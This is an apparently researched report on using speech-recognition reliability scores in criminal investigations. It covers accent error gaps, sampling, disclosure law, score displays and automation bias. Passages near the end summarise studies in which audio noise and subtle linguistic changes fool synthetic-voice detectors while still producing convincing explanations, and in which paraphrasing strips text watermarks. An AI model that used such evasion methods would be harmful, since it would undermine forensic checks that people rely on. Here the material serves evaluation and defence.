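Amazon's recogniser had a lower error rate for ChicanX speakers, its worst-served group, than any of the other recognisers had for their best-served group, but that rate was still nearly twice its rate for Caucasian Americans. A better recogniser can therefore help everyone without removing the inequality.

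The differences can be much larger for speech that is further from standard English. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites a test by Madden and colleagues in which a large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 89 percent on Jamaican Patois, compared with 30 percent for a smaller version with extra training. Such training could make more difference to what investigators can read than any change to the reliability score.

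Some measured gaps in error rates between groups are uncertain. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examines a collection in which the error rate for men appeared to be twice the rate for women, a much larger gap than in comparable studies. Some groups in the collection also had too few speakers for a reliable comparison. A police force that tests its own recogniser therefore needs many speakers from each group as well as many recordings.

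Unequal error rates also change what a "reliable" mark means. Suppose half of the 1,000 excerpts come from speakers with well-served accents and half from speakers with poorly served accents, and the classifier is right 76 percent of the time for each group.

| | Well-served accents | Poorly served accents |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 500 | 500 |
| Transcribable | 160 | 40 |
| Marked reliable | 203 | 141 |
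| Marked reliable and transcribable | 122 | 30 |
| Set aside | 297 | 359 |

The classifier sets aside 59 percent of the excerpts with well-served accents and 72 percent of the others. Among the excerpts it marks as reliable, 60 percent of those with well-served accents are transcribable, compared with about 21 percent of the others. A classifier can therefore be equally accurate for both groups while its "reliable" marks are far less trustworthy for one of them. If a suspect has a well-served accent and a witness who could clear him doesn't, investigators are more likely to have a usable record of what the suspect said than of what the witness said.

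### Sampling the excerpts set aside

Lawyers have a similar problem when a lawsuit involves millions of documents. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* describes the usual method, technology-assisted review. Lawyers first mark a sample of documents as relevant or not. The software learns from these decisions and ranks the remaining documents, and people review the ones it ranks highly. American courts accept the method. To check for relevant documents they missed, lawyers often read a random sample of the documents that nobody reviewed.

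Investigators can do the same with audio. They choose excerpts at random from everything the classifier set aside, listen to them, and count how many matter to the case. If a share r of all these excerpts matter, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them is:

chance of no finds = (1 − r)³⁰⁰

When r is 1 percent, this chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. So if investigators find nothing in 300 excerpts, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the true share is below about 1 percent. For other sample sizes, the 95 percent limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of excerpts, so finding nothing in 600 excerpts would put the share below about 0.5 percent.

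A share below 1 percent can still be a lot of evidence. If the classifier set aside 50,000 excerpts, nearly 500 could matter, and a single one might decide the case.

The calculation also assumes that listeners recognise everything relevant they hear. Lawyers can normally read the documents in their sample, but these excerpts were set aside because they are probably hard to understand. If listeners recognise only half of the relevant excerpts, finding nothing in 300 puts the true share below about 2 percent, not 1 percent. Listeners should therefore record how many excerpts they couldn't understand, because finding nothing is much weaker evidence if, say, 120 of the excerpts were unintelligible.

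An overall result is also weak evidence about a small group of speakers. If 5 percent of the excerpts are in Jamaican Patois, a sample of 300 will contain only about 15 of them. Finding nothing in those 15 is still compatible with up to 18 percent of the Patois excerpts containing what investigators are looking for. Investigators who suspect that a language, accent or location matters should sample it separately.

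Relevance can also change. Someone listening for talk of drugs may hear a remark about a dentist's appointment and count it as irrelevant, then learn a month later that it supports the suspect's alibi. Investigators would then have to listen to the sample again with the new question in mind.

Software for document review sets documents aside because they resemble others that lawyers judged irrelevant, so lawyers who find nothing relevant in a sample of those documents have some confirmation that the software worked. A reliability classifier, by contrast, sets audio aside because the transcript is probably bad, which gives investigators no reason to expect less relevant material there than elsewhere. If they find nothing in their sample, they have learned something about the recordings but very little about the classifier.

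Investigators also need to listen to a sample of the high-scored audio, because people tend to miss problems that a machine didn't flag. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with three human raters. The researchers clipped eight recordings of customer service calls, cutting off the loudest parts of the sound wave. The average human rating of audio clarity fell by at least one point out of five on all eight recordings, but the model's rating didn't fall that far on any. The model also missed the loss of clarity when the researchers reduced the recordings to a sampling rate of 8 kHz, which is standard on many telephone lines. Eight recordings are too few for a precise estimate, and the model was rating sound quality, not predicting transcription errors. Still, Sayyad and colleagues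 sensibly recommend human spot checks for the kinds of damage that a model misses.

### The duty to look for evidence that helps the defence

In England and Wales, the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* requires a code of practice to ensure that investigators pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) explains that these include lines that point away from a suspect, so investigators can't listen only for evidence of guilt. They must also keep relevant material, which means anything that appears to have some bearing on the case unless it is incapable of having any impact. A recording with a bad transcript can still be relevant in this sense.

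Relevant material that the prosecution doesn't expect to use goes on a schedule, a list that helps the prosecutor decide what to inspect. The prosecutor must disclose anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution case or assisting the defence. Even if a schedule has a general entry such as "400 hours of audio from the car", the police must identify any items that might meet this test and describe them separately. They can hardly do that for recordings that nobody has played and no machine has transcribed accurately.

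The law doesn't require police to listen to everything, however. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Disclosure Manual* says that enquiries should be proportionate. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what investigators expect to find, and they must be able to explain their decisions. A low reliability score is a poor reason for not listening, because it concerns the recogniser's accuracy and not what the speakers said. Having listened to a documented random sample is a better reason for not listening to the rest, although it wouldn't justify ignoring a particular conversation. If a suspect says that he discussed his alibi in the car on Tuesday evening, someone should listen to that evening's audio, whatever its score.

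SCL, a British association for technology law, reports in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* that the code of practice had not addressed whether technology can replace a person reviewing material. In July 2026, the government agreed to amend the code so that officers can be "aided by technology". It also promised a protocol on artificial intelligence that would cover human oversight, testing, record-keeping and bias. The Starmer government announced these plans in the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. That government has since ended, so the plans may change.

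In the United States, the main rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*. Prosecutors violate a defendant's right to due process if they suppress favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, even in good faith (Garrett and Gershowitz, 2026, *The Brady Materiality Standard*). The Court later made clear that prosecutors must also find out about favourable evidence known to others working on the case for the government, including the police.

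The rule is harder to apply to recordings that nobody has heard. In *State of Connecticut v. Michael Anthony Guerrera* (2019), a Connecticut Supreme Court case, a prison officer had listened, at the prosecution's request, to about 10 percent of the calls and visits of five men awaiting trial over an assault and murder. He chose calls made soon after the arrests and around court dates, which the prison service considered the most likely to be useful. When Guerrera later asked for his co-defendants' recordings, the officer preserved 1,552 that nobody had listened to. By then, the prison system had automatically erased many older ones.

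The court decided that *Brady* applied to the recordings the officer had heard, but not to the other 1,552. To have those reviewed, Guerrera would have had to show at least some likelihood that they contained evidence in his favour. His lawyer couldn't point to any such evidence, but said there might well be some that the defence wasn't getting "because nobody listened to it". Prosecutors had estimated that a review would take 200 to 1,000 hours. In *State v. Guerrera (Concurrence)*, a justice who agreed with the result called this burden inconsequential compared with the years a defendant might spend in prison.

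The decision gives prosecutors an awkward incentive to ask for less listening, because asking for more widens their duty to disclose. An opinion by the Texas Attorney General similarly ties the duty to what people have heard, saying that prosecutors must find out whether staff who listen to inmates' calls come across evidence that helps the defendant.

The Connecticut decision probably gives police little protection for covert recordings. The court stressed the particular facts of the case, including that the prison recorded all inmates for its own security and administrative reasons. When police hide a microphone in a suspect's car, they make the recording for the investigation, so they would have difficulty arguing that the unplayed excerpts aren't part of it. The decision also doesn't settle what happens if prosecutors have software transcribe every prison call. They could argue that nobody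 has reviewed the low-scoring calls, but the defence could reply that the prosecution had the whole collection processed for its case and chose which parts to ignore.

Giving the defence every recording doesn't solve the problem either. Criminal Legal News' *Buried in Plain Sight* describes American case files so large that no prosecutor, defender or judge could review them in full before the usual deadlines. Watching a thousand hours of video would take six weeks, day and night. The defence would have a better chance of finding something if the prosecution also handed over the reliability scores, the cut-off and a list of the excerpts nobody had played.

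## Showing a score as a number, a band, a colour or a warning

The software's developer decides how reliability scores appear to investigators who use them to choose recordings. The same prediction can appear as a number, a label, shading on the transcript or a warning. Researchers have compared several of these displays, but mostly with people doing other jobs. Showing confidence often changes how much people trust a machine, but it improves their accuracy much less consistently.

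### One score in six forms

Suppose one minute of the recording from the car gets a score of 0.62, which is the predicted agreement between the spoken words and the recogniser's text. The text includes the sentence "tell Mark to take the van to Sutton on Friday". A developer could show the investigator the score as a number, a band, a colour or a warning.

| Display | What the investigator learns | What the display leaves out | Likely misreading |
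|---|---|---|---|
| "0.62" | Where the excerpt ranks among others | How far off the prediction may be | There is a 62 percent chance that the whole text is right |
| "0.38 to 0.86" | How uncertain the prediction is | A single value to sort by | The true value can't lie outside the range |
| "Medium" | Roughly how much care the text needs | Differences within the band | The excerpt is of medium importance to the case |
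| Shading on "Mark" and "Sutton" | Which words to check first | Words the recogniser missed | The unshaded words are right |
| "Two voices overlap" | What is wrong with the sound | How bad the transcript is | Nothing else is wrong |
| A blank | The software has no text it can stand behind | Everything the recogniser got right | Nobody spoke |

To show a range, the developer has to know how large the predictor's errors usually are. If the typical error is 0.12 and the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95 percent of true agreements fall within two typical errors of the score:

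range = 0.62 ± 2 × 0.12 = 0.38 to 0.86

An investigator may find it easier to think in wrong words. If the speakers used n different words and the recogniser's only errors were replacements, Borrelli's measure of agreement can be turned around:

wrong words = n × (1 − agreement) ÷ (1 + agreement)

A score of 0.62 corresponds to about 9 wrong words out of 40 different ones, with a range of 3 to 18. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used similar wording in their experiment, "correct N times out of 10", because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities.

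Shading requires a separate score for every word, so a developer can't derive it from the single score of 0.62. Shading also can't mark a word that the recogniser dropped.

Software that withholds low-scoring text would leave this excerpt blank only if its cut-off were above 0.62. A blank avoids priming the listener with a wrong word, but a search for "Sutton" would no longer find the passage. The screen should also distinguish speech that the recogniser couldn't transcribe from silence, because an investigator needs to play the speech but not the silence.

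### The case for and against coarse labels

A score given to two decimal places usually implies more precision than the prediction has. If two excerpts score 0.62 and 0.65, and their errors are independent and typically 0.12, the chance that the higher-scored excerpt has the better transcript is only about 57 percent. Labelling both "medium" would reflect this uncertainty better than showing two different numbers.

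The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), a financial data company, uses such labels in a working transcription service that produces about 40,000 transcripts a year. LSEG's *Using Automatically Created Confidence Measures in the Transcription of Financial Events* describes how a recogniser drafts transcripts of company presentations, which staff then correct. Staff see a label of high, medium or low confidence for each recording and use it to plan their work, which resembles triage. The developers gave two reasons for hiding the numbers. Raw confidence was too high, averaging 0.88 even for wrong words after the last processing step. Recalibrating would have helped, but the developers would have had to repeat it with every new version of the recogniser, and users would have had to relearn what the numbers meant.

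The developers first used an algorithm to find natural groups among the confidence scores. It set the boundaries at 0.91 and 0.94, so a recording with a score of 0.90 would have counted as low. These groups didn't match the developers' view of good and bad transcripts, so the developers set the limits themselves: a predicted character error rate below 10 percent for high confidence, 10 to 25 percent for medium, and above 25 percent for low. LSEG's own white paper reports that 18 of 20 test recordings were labelled correctly, but it doesn't measure the time saved. A person corrects every transcript in this service, so a wrong label wastes some time but doesn't cause evidence to be lost.

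The wrong labels went to recordings with true error rates of about 6 to 9 percent, just under the limit for high confidence. Errors like these are the main argument against coarse labels. The mean squared error of LSEG's predictions was 14.07, which means a typical error of about 3.75 percentage points if the company measured error rates in percentage points. A recording with a true error rate of 8 percent would then have about a 30 percent chance of getting the wrong label, compared with 2 percent for a recording with a true rate of 2 percent. When both are labelled correctly, they get the same label, and nothing on the screen shows which one was close to the limit.

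The same problem can affect whether anyone plays an excerpt from the car. Suppose a police force labels scores below 0.5 as low and leaves those excerpts until last. With a typical error of 0.12, an excerpt scored 0.49 has a 53 percent chance of a true agreement below 0.5, and one scored 0.51 has a 47 percent chance. They are almost equally doubtful, but only the first is left until last. The software would work better if it sorted excerpts by the full score, showed the label, and marked those close to a limit.

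### Words for probability

Forensic examiners and intelligence analysts have both tried to fix the meaning of their words, but their scales measure different things. On a scale common among British forensic scientists, a likelihood ratio of up to 10 is weak or limited support for a proposition, 10 to 100 is moderate support, and 100 to 1,000 is moderately strong. The scale continues through "strong" and "very strong" to "extremely strong", for ratios above a million. Intelligence analysts instead express the probability that a statement is true. The American and British scales are similar:

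| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

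The British scale has gaps, so an analyst who thinks the probability is 38 percent has to move up or down.

A reader who confuses a forensic phrase with an intelligence phrase can seriously misread a result. Suppose a voice comparison gives a likelihood ratio of 50, and the suspect is one of 500 people who could equally well have been speaking. The odds that the suspect is the speaker rise from 1:499 to 50:499, a probability of about 9 percent. An examiner would correctly report "moderate support" for the suspect being the speaker, and an American intelligence analyst would correctly call the same conclusion "very unlikely".

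Neither intelligence scale is made for reliability scores. If 0.62 is the probability that a transcript passes a set mark, "likely to pass" is accurate on both scales. If 0.62 is a predicted agreement, "likely correct" is false, because the text probably has about nine wrong words in 40. A forensic phrase such as "moderate support" would be worse, because it would make the score look like evidence about a disputed fact.

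Even experts read the same word differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A printed scale prevents this only if readers look at it, so a label should have its range beside it, for example "medium: about 3 to 18 wrong words in 40".

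### Shading doubtful words

Shading the words that a recogniser has marked as doubtful may help someone correct a transcript. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested this idea in two stages in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*. They first ran nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings and flagged every word below a confidence cut-off. Depending on the recogniser, 41 to 55 percent of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 36 to 64 percent of the errors.

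Suppose a transcript of 1,000 words contains 80 wrong or added words. With the average figures for Whisper, an investigator would check about 90 flagged words and find 43 of the errors, but the other 37 would be unflagged. Any words that Whisper left out would be additional errors. These figures overstate how well flagging would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each recording using the correct transcript, which an investigator wouldn't have.

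In the second stage, 36 native German speakers corrected three Whisper transcripts while the recordings played, without being able to pause or replay them. Each person worked once with no underlining, once with about 4 percent of the words underlined, and once with 13 to 21 percent underlined. They removed 47 percent of the errors with no underlining, 48 percent with the lighter underlining and 45 percent with the heavier. These differences were well within chance. The lighter underlining affected where people looked, and the odds that they changed a word were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. But much of this attention probably went to words that were already right. The heavier underlining had no clear effect on which words people changed. Of the 16 people who commented on the underlining, ten found it irritating and seven said they had begun to ignore it.

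This study is the closest here to the task of correcting an interview transcript. But an investigator can replay a doubtful word, which might make the flags more useful. A study of 36 people could also easily miss a gain of a few percentage points. Kuhn and colleagues cite an older experiment with voicemail transcripts, by Burke, Amento and Isenhour, in which highlighting improved accuracy slightly but didn't save time.

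The nine recognisers' confidence was a better guide to whole transcripts than to single words. It correlated with a transcript's word error rate at between −0.42 and −0.88, but with whether a word was right at only between 0.27 and 0.54. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a label for the whole excerpt is more trustworthy than shading on a single word such as "Sutton".

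Developers also disagree about what counts as doubtful. Kuhn and colleagues used cut-offs of 0.70 to 0.88 for the lighter underlining. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025), a study of classroom captions for deaf students, used 0.995. A word with a confidence of 0.95 would be unmarked in the first display and marked as uncertain in the second, so investigators need to know the cut-off. Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers told Kafle, Yeung and Huenerfauth that they preferred captions with 5 to 15 percent of the words underlined. That underlining marked important words rather than doubtful ones, however, and people may tolerate fewer marks if half of them are false alarms.

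Developers can also convey doubt through sound. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024), 48 people read short sentences to a recogniser. A synthetic voice then read the recogniser's text back once, and the listeners decided whether it contained a mistake.

| Playback | Correct decisions | Average time per sentence |
|---|---|---|
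| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| All sentences slowed | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Only doubtful sentences slowed | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep before doubtful sentences | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

The only statistically significant difference was between slowing only the doubtful sentences and slowing every sentence, so the study doesn't establish that slowing works better than normal playback or a beep. Across all four conditions, listeners located about half of the errors but only 2 percent of the words the recogniser had added. They had a large advantage over an investigator because they had just read the correct sentence.

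### Graded highlighting in visual search

The strongest evidence for a graded display comes from people searching images. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016), volunteers looked for McDonald's restaurants in black-and-white satellite photographs. A neural network calculated the probability of a restaurant at each point. One display drew a red box wherever this probability peaked above 0.5. The other tinted the whole photograph, with stronger red where the probability was higher. Ninety people completed each of the two main experiments:

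| | No highlighting | Boxes | Graded colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with a buzzer for each wrong click | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Time spent on photographs without a restaurant, same experiment | 9.4 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 11.3 seconds |
| Restaurants found, with one answer and no buzzer | 18% | 29% | 34% |

About a quarter of the restaurants had a probability below 0.5. These got no box but could still get a faint tint. In the experiment with the buzzer, people found more of them when the display used tints than when it used boxes, so the graded display made near-misses less harmful. Graded shading may help even when the classifier is weak. In an earlier experiment, 41 people searched grids of 100 handwritten digits for the ten 2s, with help from simulated classifiers that had equal error rates of 27 to 36 percent. They found the targets faster when the shading was graded than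 when it was all-or-nothing. Kneusel and Mozer cite similar results by Cunningham and colleagues, who used clusters of coloured dots.

But in the experiment without the buzzer, boxes and graded colour both led people to report more restaurants that weren't there. When Kneusel and Mozer combined hits and false alarms into one measure, graded colour had only a marginal advantage over boxes. People also spent 1.7 seconds longer on photographs without a restaurant when they had graded colour than when they had boxes. The extra time matters more when targets are rare. Two thirds of the photographs in these experiments contained a restaurant. If only 10 of 1,000 did, and people behaved in the same way, graded colour would add about 28 minutes of searching and help them find less than one more restaurant, though that could still be worthwhile in a murder inquiry.

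Searching weeks of audio for one conversation is a similar task, and software could tint a timeline much as it tints a photograph. But the red in the photograph marked likely targets, whereas a timeline coloured by reliability would draw investigators to clear speech, whether or not it was relevant. Graded colour would be better suited to showing the probability that somebody said "Sutton". Investigators would also have to play each tinted passage to check it, whereas they can check a tinted patch of a photograph at a glance.

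### Confidence shown to pilots, lay people and clinicians

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a study in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a program that detected icing and advised on how to handle it. Ice can cause an aircraft to stall, which means that its wings or tail lose their normal airflow. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the program was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the program's accuracy better, and more often reversed their first response when it didn't work.

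As those reversals suggest, a pilot who responds wrongly to ice soon feels it in the way the aircraft handles, whereas an investigator who skips a low-scored excerpt gets no such feedback. The result for pilots is therefore encouraging mainly for tasks in which people can see the consequences of trusting the machine.

Zhang and colleagues found that knowing better when to trust a model doesn't always lead to better decisions. They asked 72 people to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave their own answer, saw information from a model, and then chose between their answer and the model's. In some groups, they had to choose without seeing the model's answer. Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, while those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally often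 whatever its confidence was.

Yet the display made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final answers. On their own, the participants were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so relying on their own judgement helped them little. An investigator's own judgement may likewise help little with whispering beside an engine, but it may help more with clear speech in a dialect the investigator knows.

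A clinician who diagnoses from a scan with a program's help is in a similar position to an examiner who judges an ambiguous recording with a verdict from a synthetic speech detector. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with a program that was right 81 percent of the time. When the program's confidence was low, which they defined as below 90 percent, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to make a diagnosis. They also report that high confidence lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which they attribute to excessive trust.

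The claim about accuracy is doubtful. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 points for high confidence, which it gives as statistically significant, and by 8.7 points for low confidence, which it gives as far from significant. These figures imply a margin of error about 30 times as large for low confidence as for high, although the margins are nearly equal for trust, agreement and time. The paper may have swapped two entries in its results. If so, the fall in accuracy could belong to low confidence, perhaps because those images were harder to diagnose. All the clinicians also used the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences.

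### Reasons beside a score

Unlike a number, a reason for low reliability can help investigators choose what to do next. If two voices overlap, investigators can try software that separates speakers. If the recogniser doesn't support the language, they can call an interpreter. Fixed rules, like those for the radio broadcasts, can supply such reasons, though these can be incomplete even when true.

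A description of the problem may be safer than an instruction. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* compared the two in another study of icing, with three groups of nine pilots. One group saw the aircraft's status, another saw commands, and a third flew without the program. Both displays helped when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those without the program, especially if they saw commands. By analogy, if audio software were mistaken, "two voices overlap" would do less harm than "skip this excerpt", but nine pilots per group is little evidence for a rule about audio.

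Explaining how a model reached its answer may do little to show users when it is uncertain. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a chart of how far each fact, such as age or occupation, shifted the model's prediction towards a high or low income. When the model is uncertain, the bars in the two directions nearly cancel out, but users have to notice this themselves. The chart had no measurable effect on when people trusted the model, though only nine people saw it, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

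Audio language models can now explain their judgements in sentences, but a fluent explanation may be false. *SARA* (Nguyen, Fleming and Le, 2026) tested five models that judge whether a voice is synthetic, asking them about features such as pauses, breathing and speed in recordings that experts had already labelled for those features. The best model was right 49.4 percent of the time, and the five models averaged about 41 percent on speed. If such a model reports that a suspect's speech is unnaturally fast, an investigator has little reason to believe it without listening to the recording.

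A model's reasons can also support its verdict when the verdict is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tried to fool the models with noise and other changes to the sound, and separately with subtle linguistic changes. The sound changes succeeded 47 percent of the time and often left reasons that no longer matched the verdict, which could serve as a warning. The linguistic changes succeeded 62 percent of the time and hardly affected how well the reasons matched the verdict, so the more successful attacks also left more convincing explanations.

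Asking the models for reasons also changed their verdicts. Granite's accuracy fell from 99.9 to 96.1 percent when it gave reasons with its verdict, mainly because it labelled more real voices as fake. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose from 92.1 to 97.0 percent. A developer who adds explanations to a detector therefore has to measure its error rate again. The explanations would also be easier to check if each one gave a time in the recording, so that an examiner could play that passage and listen for a missing breath, for example.

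### Composite scores

A score that combines several measurements can hide a serious fault in one of them. For example, a developer might average an excerpt's scores for sound quality, whether people speak one at a time, and whether the recogniser supports the language.

| | Sound quality | One voice at a time | Language supported | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech in an unsupported language | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
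| Mediocre recording | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Both excerpts get 0.62, but one has a useless transcript and needs an interpreter, while the other has a partly usable transcript and needs a careful listener. Using the lowest component score separates them, but this is too strict when a component isn't essential. For example, a recogniser can cope with some noise. A predictor trained on actual transcription errors can learn that good sound doesn't make up for the wrong language, if its training data include such cases.

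In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) rated three methods of watermarking text, which hide a statistical pattern in the text to show that a machine wrote it. They gave each method up to five points on each of 12 criteria, including peer review, documentation and robustness. To be conditionally ready for forensic use, a method needed 40 of the 60 points and had to pass three mandatory checks.

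One method, Unigram, got exactly 40 points and passed every check, yet its detector missed 25 of 30 watermarked texts. When the researchers had another program paraphrase texts that the detector had caught, the watermark disappeared in all 41 valid attempts. A rival method, KGW, failed with 37 points even though it missed fewer texts, 21 of 30.

Tamim and Khan regard this as a limit of point scores in general rather than a flaw in their framework, which seems too generous. Their first mandatory check required a method's error rates to be known but not low, so a method documented to miss most texts could still pass. A maximum miss rate of 50 percent would have ruled out all three methods. An audio software developer could likewise set a minimum for each component that can ruin a transcript on its own, and replace the 0.62 with "language not supported" whenever an excerpt falls below that minimum.

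## Over-trust and under-trust in a predicted score

Whatever form a score takes on the screen, investigators have to decide how far to rely on it. They over-trust it if they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and under-trust it if they rely on it less. Most of the concern is about over-trust, and the argument behind it has four steps:

1. A reliability score is a prediction, so some scores are wrong.
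2. Investigators treat the score as a measurement.
3. They therefore check least where the score is wrongly high.
4. A team with a score can therefore miss more than a team without one.

Some scores are wrong. Even with a cut-off of 0.9, 2 percent of the utterances that Kocharov and colleagues kept had a high error rate. Errors alone are not a reason to reject a score, because people who choose recordings without one also make predictions. A detective who skips a call because the suspect is only ringing his mother is predicting that it contains nothing useful, and nobody measures how often such predictions are wrong. The rest of the argument depends on how people respond to automated advice.

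### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, an investigator may discard a voicemail because a detector wrongly flagged it as synthetic. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it. If a transcript omits the "not" from a denial but scores 0.95, an investigator may never play the recording. A wrongly high reliability score mostly causes errors of omission, which are hard to discover because they leave no visible sign.

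*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested both kinds of error in a simple flight simulator, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

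| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt: right responses | 94% | 82% |
| 6 events with no prompt: any response | 59% | 97% |
| 6 events with a wrong prompt: prompt followed | 65% | Not applicable |
| All 100 events: right responses | 89% | 84% |

The second row shows errors of omission. Students without the aid responded to 97 percent of the six events, while students who had come to expect a prompt responded to 59 percent. Errors of commission were more common. All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one wrong prompt, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

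The students with the aid did better over all 100 events, because it helped them with the 88 it got right. The published paper's abstract, however, emphasises that the students without the aid outperformed the others, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said that the results should set off "alarm bells of concern" about cockpit design. The experiment is strong evidence that people miss what a machine doesn't flag, but it doesn't show that they would do better without the machine.

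### Knowing that a score can be wrong

Of the 40 students who had the aid, 37 correctly recalled that it was not completely reliable. On average, they underrated it, estimating that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. They still missed far more of the unannounced events than the other group did.

This is a serious objection to the second step of the argument, since these people didn't mistake a prediction for a measurement. But it also makes the worry worse, because it suggests that people can rely on a machine without believing in it. Someone who usually gets a prompt in time can stop watching the gauges closely, whatever he would say about the aid in a questionnaire. People may also misremember what they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots who described their decisions in a simulator were likely to "remember" expected cues that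 had never appeared. Similarly, an investigator could be sure that she had listened to a passage she had only read.

People respond when they learn how accurate a machine is, though perhaps not enough. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 373 people read short statements about events such as car accidents and judged whether each was true. Beside each statement, they saw a fictitious lie detector's verdict and confidence. The detector's accuracy was 89 percent for some people and 54 percent, barely better than chance, for others.

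On average, people rated statements that the better detector had labeled lies about 30 points less credible, on a 100-point scale, than statements it had labeled true. With the nearly useless detector, the difference was still about 20 points. If people had ignored that detector, the difference should have been close to zero, because people are barely better than chance at spotting lies themselves.

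A police force therefore can't assume that a warning such as "scores are estimates" will prevent over-trust. Investigators may agree with the warning and still choose where to listen based on the score alone.

### Where people check least

The closest forensic evidence on the third step comes from fingerprints. When police search a database for a mark from a crime scene, the software returns a list of similar prints, ranked from most to least similar, with a score beside each. An examiner then compares the prints with the mark. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether the list affects the examiner's conclusions.

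Dror and Wertheim used 160 marks of medium or low quality and prepared lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each. One version of each list had no matching print. In the others, the match was at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom. They sent the lists to 23 working examiners as part of their normal casework, without telling them about the study. This is a major strength, because people who know they are being tested for bias may be unusually careful. Each examiner had to reach a conclusion on every print, a total of 2,400 comparisons. In further experiments, Dror and Wertheim altered the scores, or both the scores and the order.

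The matching print's position in the list affected how examiners judged it, especially when they spent little time on the comparison. When they wrongly identified a print, it was more likely to be one from the top, even when the true match was further down. Changing the scores had no such effect.

For audio software, this suggests that the order of a list may matter more than the scores shown on it. If a developer hid the scores but still sorted recordings by them, the scores would still have much of their influence on investigators. The order may also have a stronger effect with audio, because the examiners had to look at every candidate, while an investigator with a list of 1,000 excerpts may never reach the end.

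However, the order effect may have little to do with trust in software. Dror and Wertheim point out that people tend to favour the first option even in lists with a random order. Examiners may also have ignored the scores because they could see the prints themselves. An investigator who hasn't yet played an excerpt has less evidence, so a score may affect him more.

Even careful checking may miss the errors that matter most. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) studied software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. It scores their similarity and declares a match above a threshold, so a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches. The researchers asked 801 people without special training to judge 12 pairs of photographs each. They used pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had rated as very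 similar, mixed with some pairs that showed the same person.

Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches that would pass only the most lenient setting, and 21 percent of those that could pass a much stricter one. In the strictest range, the rate of wrong acceptance also varied nearly twofold between algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate.

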